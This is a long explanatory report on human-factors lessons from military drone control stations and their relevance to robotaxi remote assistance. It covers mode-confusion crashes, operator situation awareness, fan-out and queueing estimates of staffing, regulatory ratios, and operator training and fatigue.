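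A control can also mislead a crew if it is set up incorrectly. A Reaper crashed during a training mission in Nevada after contract technicians misconfigured the throttle settings in its ground station. The pilot who inspected the station before the flight did not complete the checklist and so missed the mistake. When a different pilot later moved the throttle to change altitude, the engine went into reverse thrust and the aircraft stalled, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

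Much the same happened during a handover in November 2015. A Reaper with a failed starter generator had to divert to another launch and recovery crew, who tried to take control before calibrating their station for a Reaper. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost some of its flight controls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the mission crew regained control but could no longer land the aircraft safely, so an instructor pilot deliberately crashed it in a remote area.

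In both cases, pilots moved or took over a throttle with no easy way to see its effect in advance. A station could check the throttle on the ground by prompting the pilot to move it through its range and comparing the resulting commands with the expected ones. Before taking control in flight, the receiving station could display the thrust it would command.

The Reaper that crashed on take-off on 11 February 2024, in US Africa Command's region, was using its automatic take-off system. Its throttle was correctly configured, as far as the public summary shows, but the pilot had left it in the wrong position. The checklist includes pushing the throttle to 100% after starting an automatic take-off. Forgetting this step has no obvious effect at first, because the software controls the thrust, but the engine follows the throttle once the software returns control to the pilot.

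The pilot disengaged the automatic system at a lower altitude than intended, without first pushing the throttle forward, so thrust dropped when the aircraft had little height to spare. The pilot increased the throttle too late, and the aircraft hit the ground beyond the end of the runway. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* puts the loss at $25.8 million and attributes the crash to the pilot, with poor teamwork as a contributing factor.

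Control engineers' standard remedy for this is bumpless transfer. When a person takes over, the system starts from the automation's last setting and changes it only in response to the person's next input. On a Reaper, the engine would keep its take-off thrust until the pilot moved the lever. The lever would then no longer show the actual thrust, so the display would have to make the difference obvious.

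At Nogales, in Nevada and in the 2024 crash, somebody skipped a checklist step that would have prevented the accident. They should have followed the checklist, but checklists are most useful for steps that need human judgment. Comparing a lever's position with an engine setting doesn't need judgment, and a computer can do it every time, even at four in the morning when a console has just frozen.

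### What a remote assistant has to take in

Remote robotaxi assistants rarely have to operate a fuel lever, but they do have to understand a street they were not watching a few seconds earlier, which is harder. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

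*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) used interviews with experts to set out the steps of a remote session. The operator receives a notification, checks and confirms it, and only then connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. When driving remotely, the operator steers past the problem, brings the vehicle to a safe state, asks it to resume driving itself, and monitors it until disconnecting. One expert said that remote driving pays only if operators spend their waiting time on other work, such as monitoring the fleet. Operators who work this way will usually be thinking about something else when a request comes in.

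Getting oriented takes longer than people might expect. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road. Participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' relative speeds.

The vehicle's message also greatly affects how long operators take to understand a situation. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, Scholtz and colleagues (2004) found that remote operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and about 162 seconds when it could not report what was wrong.

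Since Waymo's exchanges take only seconds on average, its assistants must either need much less awareness of the scene than the people in these experiments or sometimes answer without enough of it. A narrow question reduces what they need to know. For example, an assistant can say which lane some cones close without knowing the speed of a car two lanes over. But it also directs attention to what the software has identified as important, so the assistant may miss a person standing just outside the cones.

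More cameras can help, but they add states that an operator has to remember. Yanco and Drury (2004) described a robot rescue competition in which an operator turned a robot's camera to the side for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. Thinking the camera faced forwards, the operator drove the robot into the crowd. Similar mode confusion could lead a Waymo assistant who rewinds a car's video to mistake the recording for the live picture, unless the screen makes the difference very hard to miss.

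A control station can also convey information through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored a simulated or automated ground vehicle and an aerial drone for hazards, using visual cues, touch cues or both.

Participants reported better awareness with touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and they did not report a higher workload. This is promising, but participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something important. Participants also monitored the vehicles throughout, so the finding applies better to staff who watch a fleet, as Zoox's do, than to an assistant who joins after the car has stopped.

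### The shuttle in Orlando

Cummings's main example of mode confusion on the road is a shuttle bus crash in Orlando. Some companies operate automated shuttles with ordinary video game controllers, and she told Axios in March 2026 that the resulting mode confusion was a factor in the "recent" crash. The article does not identify it further.

News reports describe two candidates from 2023, both involving shuttles run by a company called Beep. On 22 August, two days after the service began, a shuttle and a city bus collided on Terry Avenue. *Autonomous Shuttle Crashes Two Days After Launch* (Hope, 2023) quotes a police statement that both vehicles had minor cosmetic damage. Based on a passenger's video, Hope thought the shuttle had moved off without detecting the bus. On 4 November, a shuttle hit another bus at an intersection, again without injuries.

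Bungalower's *semi autonomous bus service suspended until further notice* (2023) relays a newspaper report that Beep's chief executive blamed the attendant. The city suspended the service and said it was reviewing the incidents with NHTSA. No official finding on either crash seems to be public, and neither article mentions a game controller. Cummings may know more than the public accounts contain, or may mean a different crash. Until an investigation confirms Cummings's account, the Orlando case is weak evidence for mode confusion. The 2023 shuttles also had an attendant on board, so a mistake with a controller would not have been a failure of remote operation.

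The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* is an official account of an earlier shuttle crash, in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. A truck slowly reversed into the shuttle, which had stopped for it. The attendant needed a hand-held controller to drive manually or sound the horn, but it was in a closed storage space at one end of the shuttle. The attendant pressed the emergency stop and waved at the truck driver, but the truck hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped.

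The investigators mainly blamed the truck driver, but they also found that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The operating company then told attendants to keep the controller at hand. The controller's design made mode confusion possible, though this played no part in the crash. One button switched the shuttle to manual mode, and pressing it together with another button switched the shuttle back to autonomous mode. Letting go of the main control button applied the emergency brake, which was a sensible safety feature.

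### Design rules for the road

The rule that a control should always do the same thing applies most directly to remote driving, where a person steers and brakes, but it also applies to the buttons an assistant uses to answer questions. If one prompt asks whether the road is clear and another asks whether a bus is loading children, "No" keeps the car waiting in the first case and lets it go in the second. An assistant answering dozens of prompts an hour could easily press the wrong button. Labelling the buttons with their consequences, such as "stay stopped" and "may proceed", and splitting up compound questions like the one in Austin would both make this less likely.

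Handover also needs care on the road, because an assistant moves from one car to the next all day. Two accidents with Army Shadow drones show how a command meant for one vehicle can reach another. After one Shadow was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna never received it. The crew then took control of another Shadow as it came in to land. Their station was still waiting for a reply to the stop command, so the second aircraft received it and crashed. Williams attributed this partly to a skipped checklist and partly to a display that did not clearly show the command was still pending.

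A robotaxi company could prevent the equivalent by tying every answer to a specific car and request, and deleting unsent answers when the assistant moves on. The car would then reject an answer meant for another car. This is easy to do in software, and companies may well do it already, but Markey's published correspondence gives little detail on such safeguards.

The 2024 take-off crash suggests that remote driving systems should check that the controls match before the person takes over. If a car has stopped with its front wheels turned left and the remote driver's steering wheel is straight, the car could swing unexpectedly. It should stay still until the two match. A strict check could be dangerous in the air, but it is much easier to justify for a stopped car. The exception is a car stopped somewhere dangerous, where the system should show the remote driver how to correct the mismatch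 quickly.

The Nogales alarms show that, in any control room, an urgent fault should look and sound different from a minor one, and a frozen screen should be marked as frozen. Frozen video of an empty street is especially dangerous because the street still looks safe to drive on. A running clock on the picture would help, as would blanking the picture when new frames stop arriving.

The rules about engines and stalls matter much less for cars, because a robotaxi that loses power at low speed can roll to a stop.

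### Testing the station

Williams concluded that analysing the controls and procedures could have predicted many of the military's accidents. One way to analyse them is fuzzing, a software-testing method in which engineers feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks. *HIFuzz* (2023) applied it to the ways people interact with small drones. In some tests, the throttle was in the wrong position for a human takeover. In others, the autopilot failed to recognise that a person had intervened, so both tried to control the drone at once, and one of these tests ended in a crash. In most of the other problems, people lost track of what the drone was doing after a mode change.

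Robotaxi companies could test their stations the same way. They could have a simulated assistant answer twice, answer after the car has moved, or reply to the previous car's question. For remote driving, they could start with the steering wheel turned or drop the connection halfway through a handover. These tests don't need human participants, so a company could run thousands of them whenever it changes the software.

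Tests with people are still needed to find out whether assistants understand what they see. A good method is to pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask where the pedestrians were or whether the bus had its signals on. This measures awareness more directly than asking people how aware they felt. Some scenes should have no clear answer, to also test whether assistants will say that they can't tell.

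*Introducing ROADS*, the roadworks study, measured usability, task load and acceptance, and singled out "neglected time" as its most important measure of efficiency. That measure is useful to a company that wants its staff to handle many requests. But a safety test has to count wrong answers as well as speed, because an interface could score well on efficiency by encouraging people to answer before they have looked properly.

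Showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a company that wants to be 95% confident that assistants misread fewer than one scene in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake. At 30 seconds each, these would take 25 hours in total, or under half an hour per person for a team of 70. The trials would have to resemble real requests, and assistants who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

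Waiting for crashes to reveal a bad design would take much longer, and the crash data might not reveal it at all. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The analysts sorted the crashes by type of collision and recorded whether a safety driver was present, but they had no category for remote staff or their controls. They also included only crashes in which the automated driving system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact, which could leave out a crash after a longer spell of remote driving. The military's drone records were patchy, but Williams could still use them to find the accidents in which a person had misread a display.

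## Working out how many vehicles one person can supervise

A better control station lets one person supervise more vehicles because each vehicle takes less of their time. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively. A Reaper's crew has a fan-out of one half, since two people fly one aircraft, while Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. These ratios alone don't show whether staff are overloaded, because that also depends on how often a vehicle needs help and how long the help takes.

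### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with how long a user can safely ignore a robot. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The robot's neglect time (NT) is how long it works acceptably after the user turns away. Its interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it going again, including time to think as well as press buttons.

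One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the user is busy for IT of it. The robot therefore takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the user's attention, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula with a robot whose neglect time is as long as three interactions. While it runs alone, the user can attend to three other robots, which makes four in total. A person steering a car by hand can hardly look away, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is 1.

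For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues require every robot to run alone long enough for the user to attend to the others. One vehicle that needs a lot of attention can therefore make a team unmanageable, even if the average demand per vehicle seems acceptable.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This dependence makes neglect time hard to define for a robotaxi that has stopped to wait for an answer. If standing still is acceptable, the company can neglect the car almost indefinitely and the fan-out is very large, but if the car is blocking an ambulance, its neglect time ended when it stopped.

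Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how much the number varies. They had eight people race for prize money, each with 18 simulated robots that had to find 10 targets in a maze, and counted how many robots each person kept moving on average. (Earlier volunteers, paid just to turn up, had not always tried very hard.)

| Robot's behaviour at an obstacle | Average robots moving, dense maze | Average robots moving, sparser maze |
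|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, cut the planning robots' fan-out in the dense maze from 5.1 to 4.0. Fan-out for the same kind of robot therefore ranged from 4 to 9, depending on the maze and the screen. Similarly, a robotaxi company's ratio of vehicles to supervisors for quiet suburbs probably won't hold downtown.

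Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck. The times were much too long, because real users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot to sort out small problems. Users also had to work out which robot needed them and recall what it had been doing, which probably takes longer with more robots. The simple formula doesn't include this time if interaction time is measured in a test with one robot.

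### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

The formula also treats the user as always free and always aware of which vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding waiting times. (This is the same Cummings who now criticises robotaxi companies.) They distinguished three reasons for a vehicle to wait:

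- **Interaction:** the operator is working on this vehicle's problem but hasn't solved it yet.
- **Queueing:** the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help.

Interaction time already includes the wait for a solution. The other two add up to an extra waiting time, WT, which goes below the line:

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

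Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes alone and then needs 60 seconds of attention. With invented but reasonable waits, the fan-out falls by more than half:

| What the calculation includes | Time per problem | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 60 s | 1 + 600/60 = 11 |
| Plus 30 s in a queue | 90 s | 1 + 600/90 = 7.7, so 7 drones |
| Plus 60 s before anyone notices | 150 s | 1 + 600/150 = 5 |

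The drone and the operator's skill at solving problems are the same in every row. Five drones cause shorter queues than eleven, so a planner should measure the waits with a fleet of about the intended size. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

To measure the waits, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The drones flew themselves. The operators changed routes to avoid new threats, handled the weapons and answered questions from a simulated commander. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

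Each person used one of four versions of the planning software. The most basic showed the schedule as a table of text, and the next showed it as a timeline. Another added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, an approach called management by exception.

On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the operator dealt with its problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Waiting to be noticed made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% with management by exception and by up to 67% with other software.

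Unexpectedly, people using the software that made suggestions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session. Only three people used each version, so this could be partly chance. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds would not carry over to a real mission. The finding that most waiting came from unnoticed problems is more useful, because it suggests that good alerts would help a drone operator more than faster ways to enter commands.

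Robotaxi companies have mostly built that alert into their systems. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says its software assigns each help request to a staff member, who can't connect to cars at will. Waymo also assigns requests automatically. An assistant therefore doesn't have to notice which of 43 cars has stopped, so the largest wait in the drone experiment should almost disappear, except for problems the car doesn't detect.

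### How many drones people managed in simulations

By 2008, simulations had produced estimates that one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, according to Cummings and Mitchell. The estimates vary widely mainly because the operators were doing different jobs.

The figure of 12 comes from an experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain with simulated Tomahawk missiles. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, and the operator only managed their targets. In other experiments, where operators also had to approve plans or help with navigation, the number was usually four or five. When one person had to manage both the route and the camera, even two aircraft were difficult unless the automation was reliable.

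Every experiment in this group left the basic flying to an autopilot rather than having one person hand-fly several aircraft. This supports the robotaxi companies' general approach of using remote assistants who answer occasional questions, since one assistant can serve many cars but a remote driver can steer only one. It doesn't support any particular ratio of cars to assistants, because supervising a missile on a one-way trip has little in common with supervising a car.

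### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Giving each person fewer vehicles prevents overload, but it can leave people with too little to do. Predator crews worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of that time watching and waiting.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reproduced this in a four-hour simulation. Each participant supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, and the software needed a response only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Cameras recorded whether participants were paying attention to the screen. The 30 people with complete data were distracted for almost half the time on average.

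They also made unnecessary work for themselves. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the task required their input about 5% of the time, but most spent 11% of the time on it.

The best performer also paid the most attention. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and managed this by switching back to the screen at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

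The experiment shows that people can do well with brief, regular checks. It doesn't really support MIT News's conclusion that a little distraction improves performance, because nobody assigned some participants to be distracted and others not. The simulated vehicles also took almost an hour to cross the map, so participants missed little by looking away for a minute. Someone monitoring cars in traffic could miss a great deal in that time.

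The result matters less for assistants who wait for an alert than for people who must spot trouble unprompted. Zoox's staff, who monitor the fleet between requests, are closer to the people in the experiment, as are assistants at any company with so many staff that each rarely gets a request.

### One pilot and four Predators

The Air Force tried to put a higher fan-out into practice while much of this research was still under way. Its Multi-Aircraft Control system let one pilot control up to four Predators from a single ground station. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes the first tests over southern Nevada in September 2005, with two aircraft on the first two days and four on the next two. The test pilots were impressed with the picture the system gave them of all the aircraft.

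The system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes the plan, in which the pilot would attack a target with one Predator while the other three stayed near fixed targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator. Four Predators therefore needed five people instead of eight, but the fan-out for the whole crew was still only 0.8 aircraft per person.

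Having one crew fly several drones did not become normal practice. In May 2009, General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said the service was flying each Predator with one crew from one station, and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating". SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009) reported his remarks.

It is not clear from the public record why the four-aircraft system lapsed. One likely difficulty is that it relied on three of the four aircraft needing little attention. The Reaper that lost its engine in August 2025 occupied its pilot, sensor operator and several helpers for about ten minutes. If that pilot had also been responsible for three other aircraft, someone else would have had to take them over at once, or they would have had to fly unsupervised. A low average workload over the night would not have prevented this.

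Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who had helped run the 2002 experiment on consent and exception, later told a workshop that controlling several drones offers many advantages "when perfected". He named workload and managing attention as major challenges, according to the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018).

*AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reported that an ordinary crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers on 6 December 2023. That is a fan-out of 1.5 vehicles per person, three times the usual figure for a Reaper. The flight came 18 years after the first four-Predator flight, and the report treated it as a major step forward.

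Robotaxi companies therefore have each person supervise far more vehicles than the Air Force ever did routinely. A Reaper crew spends most of its time on the mission, such as following a person or watching a house, rather than on keeping the aircraft in the air. A robotaxi's mission is to drive somewhere, which its software does, so the difference is less worrying than it sounds. But robotaxi supervisors can also face the military's problem of several vehicles needing attention at once.

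### Why a shared pool is a queue

Fan-out describes one person with a fixed set of vehicles. Waymo's assistants work as a shared pool, which is better modelled with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines such as those at call centres and supermarket checkouts. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recommends it for estimating how many remote staff are needed. The paper also calls it doubtful that companies will ever employ one operator per vehicle, because the only saving over an ordinary driver would be the lower wages of outsourced workers.

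The basic model needs three numbers: how many requests arrive per second (λ), how many seconds an assistant spends on each (*s*), and how many assistants are on duty (*c*). The share of time each assistant is busy is then

ρ = λ*s* / *c*

Waits are much shorter when assistants share requests. Suppose 70 assistants are each busy 70% of the time, and requests arrive at random and take 20 seconds on average, with considerable variation. If each assistant had a separate group of cars, the assistant would be busy when 70% of requests arrived. The average wait would be ρ*s* / (1 − ρ), or about 47 seconds, where ρ is the fraction of time the assistant is busy and *s* is the average time per request. If the same 70 people share all the requests, only about 3 requests in 1,000 have to wait, because on average 21 people are free.

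*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found the same kind of benefit in a model of automated cars merging into traffic in three counties. One team covering all three counties needed fewer supervisors than three separate teams, partly because demand was uneven. Los Angeles County, for instance, had an unpredictable afternoon spike.

The study expressed reliability in "nines", so 99.93% counts as three nines. If there were 8,800 requests an hour and someone was free to take 99.93% of them, about six an hour would still have no one to take them.

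A large pool only helps if its members can do one another's work. Waymo's certificates limit this, as does its separate Event Response Team for collisions. If a team of five people each spent 20 minutes on an incident and were busy 70% of the time, as before, about 38% of incidents would have to wait, and the average wait over all incidents would be about five minutes. The size of Waymo's team isn't public, so these figures only illustrate why the most serious requests could wait longest.

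Handling several vehicles in parallel raises a similar difficulty. *Introducing ROADS* cites researchers who asked how many extra people are needed when someone supervising several small automated carts has to take over one of them. Each remaining cart could need its own supervisor. The study's own design gave the operator a second display with another vehicle's front camera, so that the operator could help one car while watching the next. That may save time, but it also splits the operator's attention between two streets.

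### Waymo's 70 assistants and 3,000 cars

Waymo told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, but the same letter included the staff and fleet figures needed to calculate the average. Those figures and the fleet's mileage, more than 4 million miles a week, are enough to estimate how often the cars could send requests for help.

The calculation assumes that an assistant spends 20 seconds on each request, since Waymo gives no figure more exact than "seconds". It also assumes that assistants can be busy 70% of the time, because several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that performance gets significantly worse above that level.

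1. Each assistant has 3,600 × 0.7 = 2,520 busy seconds an hour, enough for 126 requests.
2. Seventy assistants can therefore answer 70 × 126 = 8,820 requests an hour.
3. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour.
4. The pool could cope if the cars asked for help once every 23,800 / 8,820 = 2.7 miles.

The result depends heavily on the handling time:

| Time per request | Requests the pool can answer per hour | Miles driven per request | Requests per paid ride |
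|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 8,820 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 60 s | 2,940 | 8.1 | 1.2 |

This is the most the staff could handle, not an estimate of how often Waymo's cars request help. The actual rate is confidential and may be far lower. Most requests also resolve themselves before an assistant replies, so they may take less than the full handling time.

The ceiling is probably also somewhat too high because it spreads the miles evenly over the week, while people take more taxis on a Saturday evening than at 4 a.m. on a Tuesday. If the fleet drove twice its average hourly distance in a busy hour, with the same 70 people on duty and each request for help taking 20 seconds, the cars could make only one request every 5.4 miles. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, which should reduce this problem.

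An assistant working at the 70% limit would also get a new request about every 29 seconds. That limit comes from research on people managing vehicles in simulations, not on people making quick judgments about one unfamiliar street after another. Some assistants might tire or start answering by habit at workloads well below 70%.

Even with these reservations, 43 cars per person is not in itself evidence of overload. The assistants would be overloaded only if the cars needed help more than once every few miles, or if each request took much longer than Waymo implies. Only Waymo has the data to settle the question. If there were 20,000 cars, each driving as much as today's, and still only 70 assistants, they could keep up with at most one request per car every 18 miles if requests took 20 seconds each, or every 54 miles if they took 60 seconds.

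### When many cars ask at once

An operator's average workload does not show the busiest moments, which matter most in deciding how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, estimated from tests of a single robot that ten of them would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. But the paper warns that these averages set no limit on how many robots request help at once or how long they wait. It suggests staggering the robots' work so that requests don't overlap, which a company can do in a laboratory but not on a road network during a storm.

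Requests that overlap by chance are not a serious problem for a large pool. In the model with 70 assistants and 20-second requests, the average wait is only about three seconds even when the assistants are busy 95% of the time, although more than half of requests then have to wait. A parade, a flood or a citywide power cut like the one in San Francisco can make many cars request help at once, which is a far worse problem.

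The table shows how long it would take for the last car to get its answer if 70 assistants dropped everything else:

| Cars asking at the same moment | Last answer, 20 s per request | Last answer, 60 s per request |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 s | 1 min |
| 350 | 1 min 40 s | 5 min |
| 1,000 | 5 min | 15 min |
| 3,000 | 14 min 20 s | 43 min |

The rest of the fleet would still need help. If ordinary requests took up 70% of the pool's working time, only 30% would be left for the backlog. Clearing 1,000 extra requests would then take about 16 minutes instead of five if each took 20 seconds, and about 48 minutes if each took 60 seconds.

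If requests keep arriving faster than the staff can answer them, the queue never clears. Seventy people working without a pause can answer 12,600 requests an hour if each takes 20 seconds. If 15,000 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour, and after half an hour a new request waits nearly six minutes. The number of requests and the time per request are likely to rise together, because each stopped car may block others that then send their own requests, and an unusual situation probably takes longer to assess than a few cones.

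Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year. Companies can also reduce demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service is sensible, but an air force usually can't do the same because its aircraft are already in the air. Withdrawing cars works best before a surge, because a car that is already stuck can't simply leave the road.

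### Ratios in law

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully automated taxis operate without safety staff on board in areas where the city government agrees, as long as there is at least one remote safety worker for every three vehicles. In the United States, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* found in 2024 that some states required remote operators to be available during driverless testing, but no jurisdiction required one for each vehicle.

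At the Chinese ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. In a surge of 1,000 simultaneous requests, every car would get an assistant immediately. On an ordinary day, however, even the full 8,820 requests an hour would keep those 1,000 people busy only 4.9% of the time. The workload in the boredom experiment was almost the same, and people there were distracted for almost half of the session.

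An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting, but the ratio doesn't reward companies for better software, since a car that needs help once a month requires as many staff as one that needs it every mile. A company can also meet the ratio and still provide poor service if each request takes too long or the staff lack the right certificates.

A limit on waiting time would address the problem more directly. A regulator could require, for example, that within 30 seconds a person begin handling 99% of requests from cars stopped in traffic. Performance would be measured separately for the busiest hours and for each type of request. The company could meet the standard with more people, better software or fewer cars on the road. To check compliance, the regulator would need the request logs that Waymo now treats as confidential.

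## Choosing and training remote operators

A limit on waiting time can ensure that a stranded car gets a quick answer, but whether the answer is right depends partly on whom a company hires, how it trains them and how tired they are. Axios relays Cummings's point that the military changed its training for drone operators once it better understood the skills they needed. This took the US Air Force about 15 years.

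### A separate career for drone pilots

The Air Force first staffed its drones with retrained pilots of crewed aircraft and with some new graduates of pilot training who would otherwise have gone on to advanced flying. In 2010, it created a separate career field, 18X, for pilots who specialise in drones.

In December 2013, 249 of the Air Force's 1,366 drone pilots were specialists, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Six years later, 1,127 of 1,768 were specialists. The number of other drone pilots fell from 1,117 to 641, so specialists accounted for all of the growth.

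The new field also seems to have made the job a better career. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that drone pilots' promotion rates have risen and have been similar to other pilots' since 2013. Air Force officials said the dedicated field had produced more competitive candidates.

Specialists start with flight training in Colorado, then practise instrument flying in simulators in Texas. They learn to operate the Reaper at a dedicated school and finish with their own squadron's missions. The training takes about a year.

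To select crews, Air Force psychologists used job analysis, in which they break a job into tasks and ask experienced workers what abilities each task requires. Chappelle, McDonald and King did this for Predator and Reaper sensor operators in 2010. The abilities they listed included visual attention, spatial reasoning, composure and teamwork. They also thought recruits should know before training that the job involves helping to kill people. GAO explains that willingness to do so was critical to job satisfaction and to whether people stayed, though not to performance. The Air Force doesn't seem to have fully followed this advice. In 10 of GAO's 14 focus groups in 2019, participants said that they or their colleagues had not understood this part of the job at first.

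The Air Force also struggled to deliver the training it had designed. In 2015, GAO sampled records from seven drone units and found that only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2019, the main Reaper school, in New Mexico, still set its number of instructor posts for a 49-day course, although the course had grown to 83 days. Contractors gave 53% of the instruction, active-duty staff gave 27%, and nobody gave the remaining 20%. Of 25 new instructors, 17 had never taught in a squadron. The Air Force responded by temporarily suspending about 15% of the training.

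A robotaxi company that grows quickly could have the same trouble. Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet by the end of 2027, and the experienced assistants who could teach newcomers are also the ones it most needs to answer requests.

### The Army's enlisted operators

The Army gave the job to enlisted soldiers and did not require flying experience. Cummings wrote in 2010 that the Army could train an operator in about 10 weeks, while the Air Force required two years of pilot training for aircraft with the same capabilities. She blamed the difference on the Air Force's pilot-centred culture.

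The Army could train its operators in 10 weeks partly because they pointed and clicked instead of using a joystick. Short training seems to work when software handles the tasks that take longest to learn, such as landing.

The Air Force was slow to follow. In 2014, GAO urged it to consider other groups of staff as drone pilots, but the service decided against enlisted pilots, ExecutiveGov reported. The next year, it announced that enlisted airmen would train to fly the Global Hawk, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). The Global Hawk was a sensible place to start because its pilots use a keyboard and mouse. In 2020, Reaper pilots were still officers.

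### Whether flying experience helps

*Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements* (Williams, 2007) describes a 1973 experiment in which Fogel and colleagues had three groups fly a simulated strike drone with a joystick: Navy attack pilots, hobbyists who flew radio-controlled aircraft, and people with neither kind of experience. The Navy pilots scored best, but the other two groups improved significantly over the sessions. The researchers suggested that short simulator training could bring many more people up to the required standard. All three groups also flew better with a joystick that set the aircraft's bank and pitch than with one that moved its control surfaces directly.

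In 2002, Schreiber and colleagues compared seven groups learning to fly the Predator. People who had never flown did significantly worse than the rest, and people who had already flown the Predator did significantly better. The other groups performed about equally well, despite having different amounts and kinds of flying experience.

Flying experience therefore helps with hand-flying, but having a lot of it may help little more than having some. Neither experiment shows whether it helps with talking to air traffic control or managing airspace. Schreiber and colleagues noted that they tested only stick-and-rudder skills, and they did not examine whether simulator training would work as well as real flying.

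For cars, the closest equivalent is driving experience. It ought to help a Tesla operator who has to steer around a barricade. It probably also helps a remote assistant, who doesn't steer, to recognise what is happening in a street. No public study seems to have compared assistants with and without driving experience.

Williams's review was part of an effort to set medical standards for drone pilots. It notes that a pilot's sudden collapse has the same effect as losing the link to the drone, which many drones already have procedures to handle. Similarly, a robotaxi should be able to cope if its remote assistant faints and never replies. An exhausted assistant is more dangerous because they may reply with the wrong answer.

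### Tired crews

GAO's 14 focus groups brought together 105 Reaper pilots and sensor operators at three bases. The table shows how many groups raised each problem.

| Problem | Groups (of 14) | Could it affect robotaxi staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent changes of shift | 12 | Yes, if a company rotates shifts |
| Too little sleep | 12 | Yes |
| Harm to family or social life | 13 | Yes, especially on night shifts |
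| Strain on the back, neck, eyes or hearing | 12 | Yes |
| Witnessing or causing violence | 13 | Only rarely, after a serious crash |

These figures count groups, so they don't mean that 12 in 14 crew members slept badly. Unit leaders recruited the participants mainly based on availability, and GAO warns against generalising from them.

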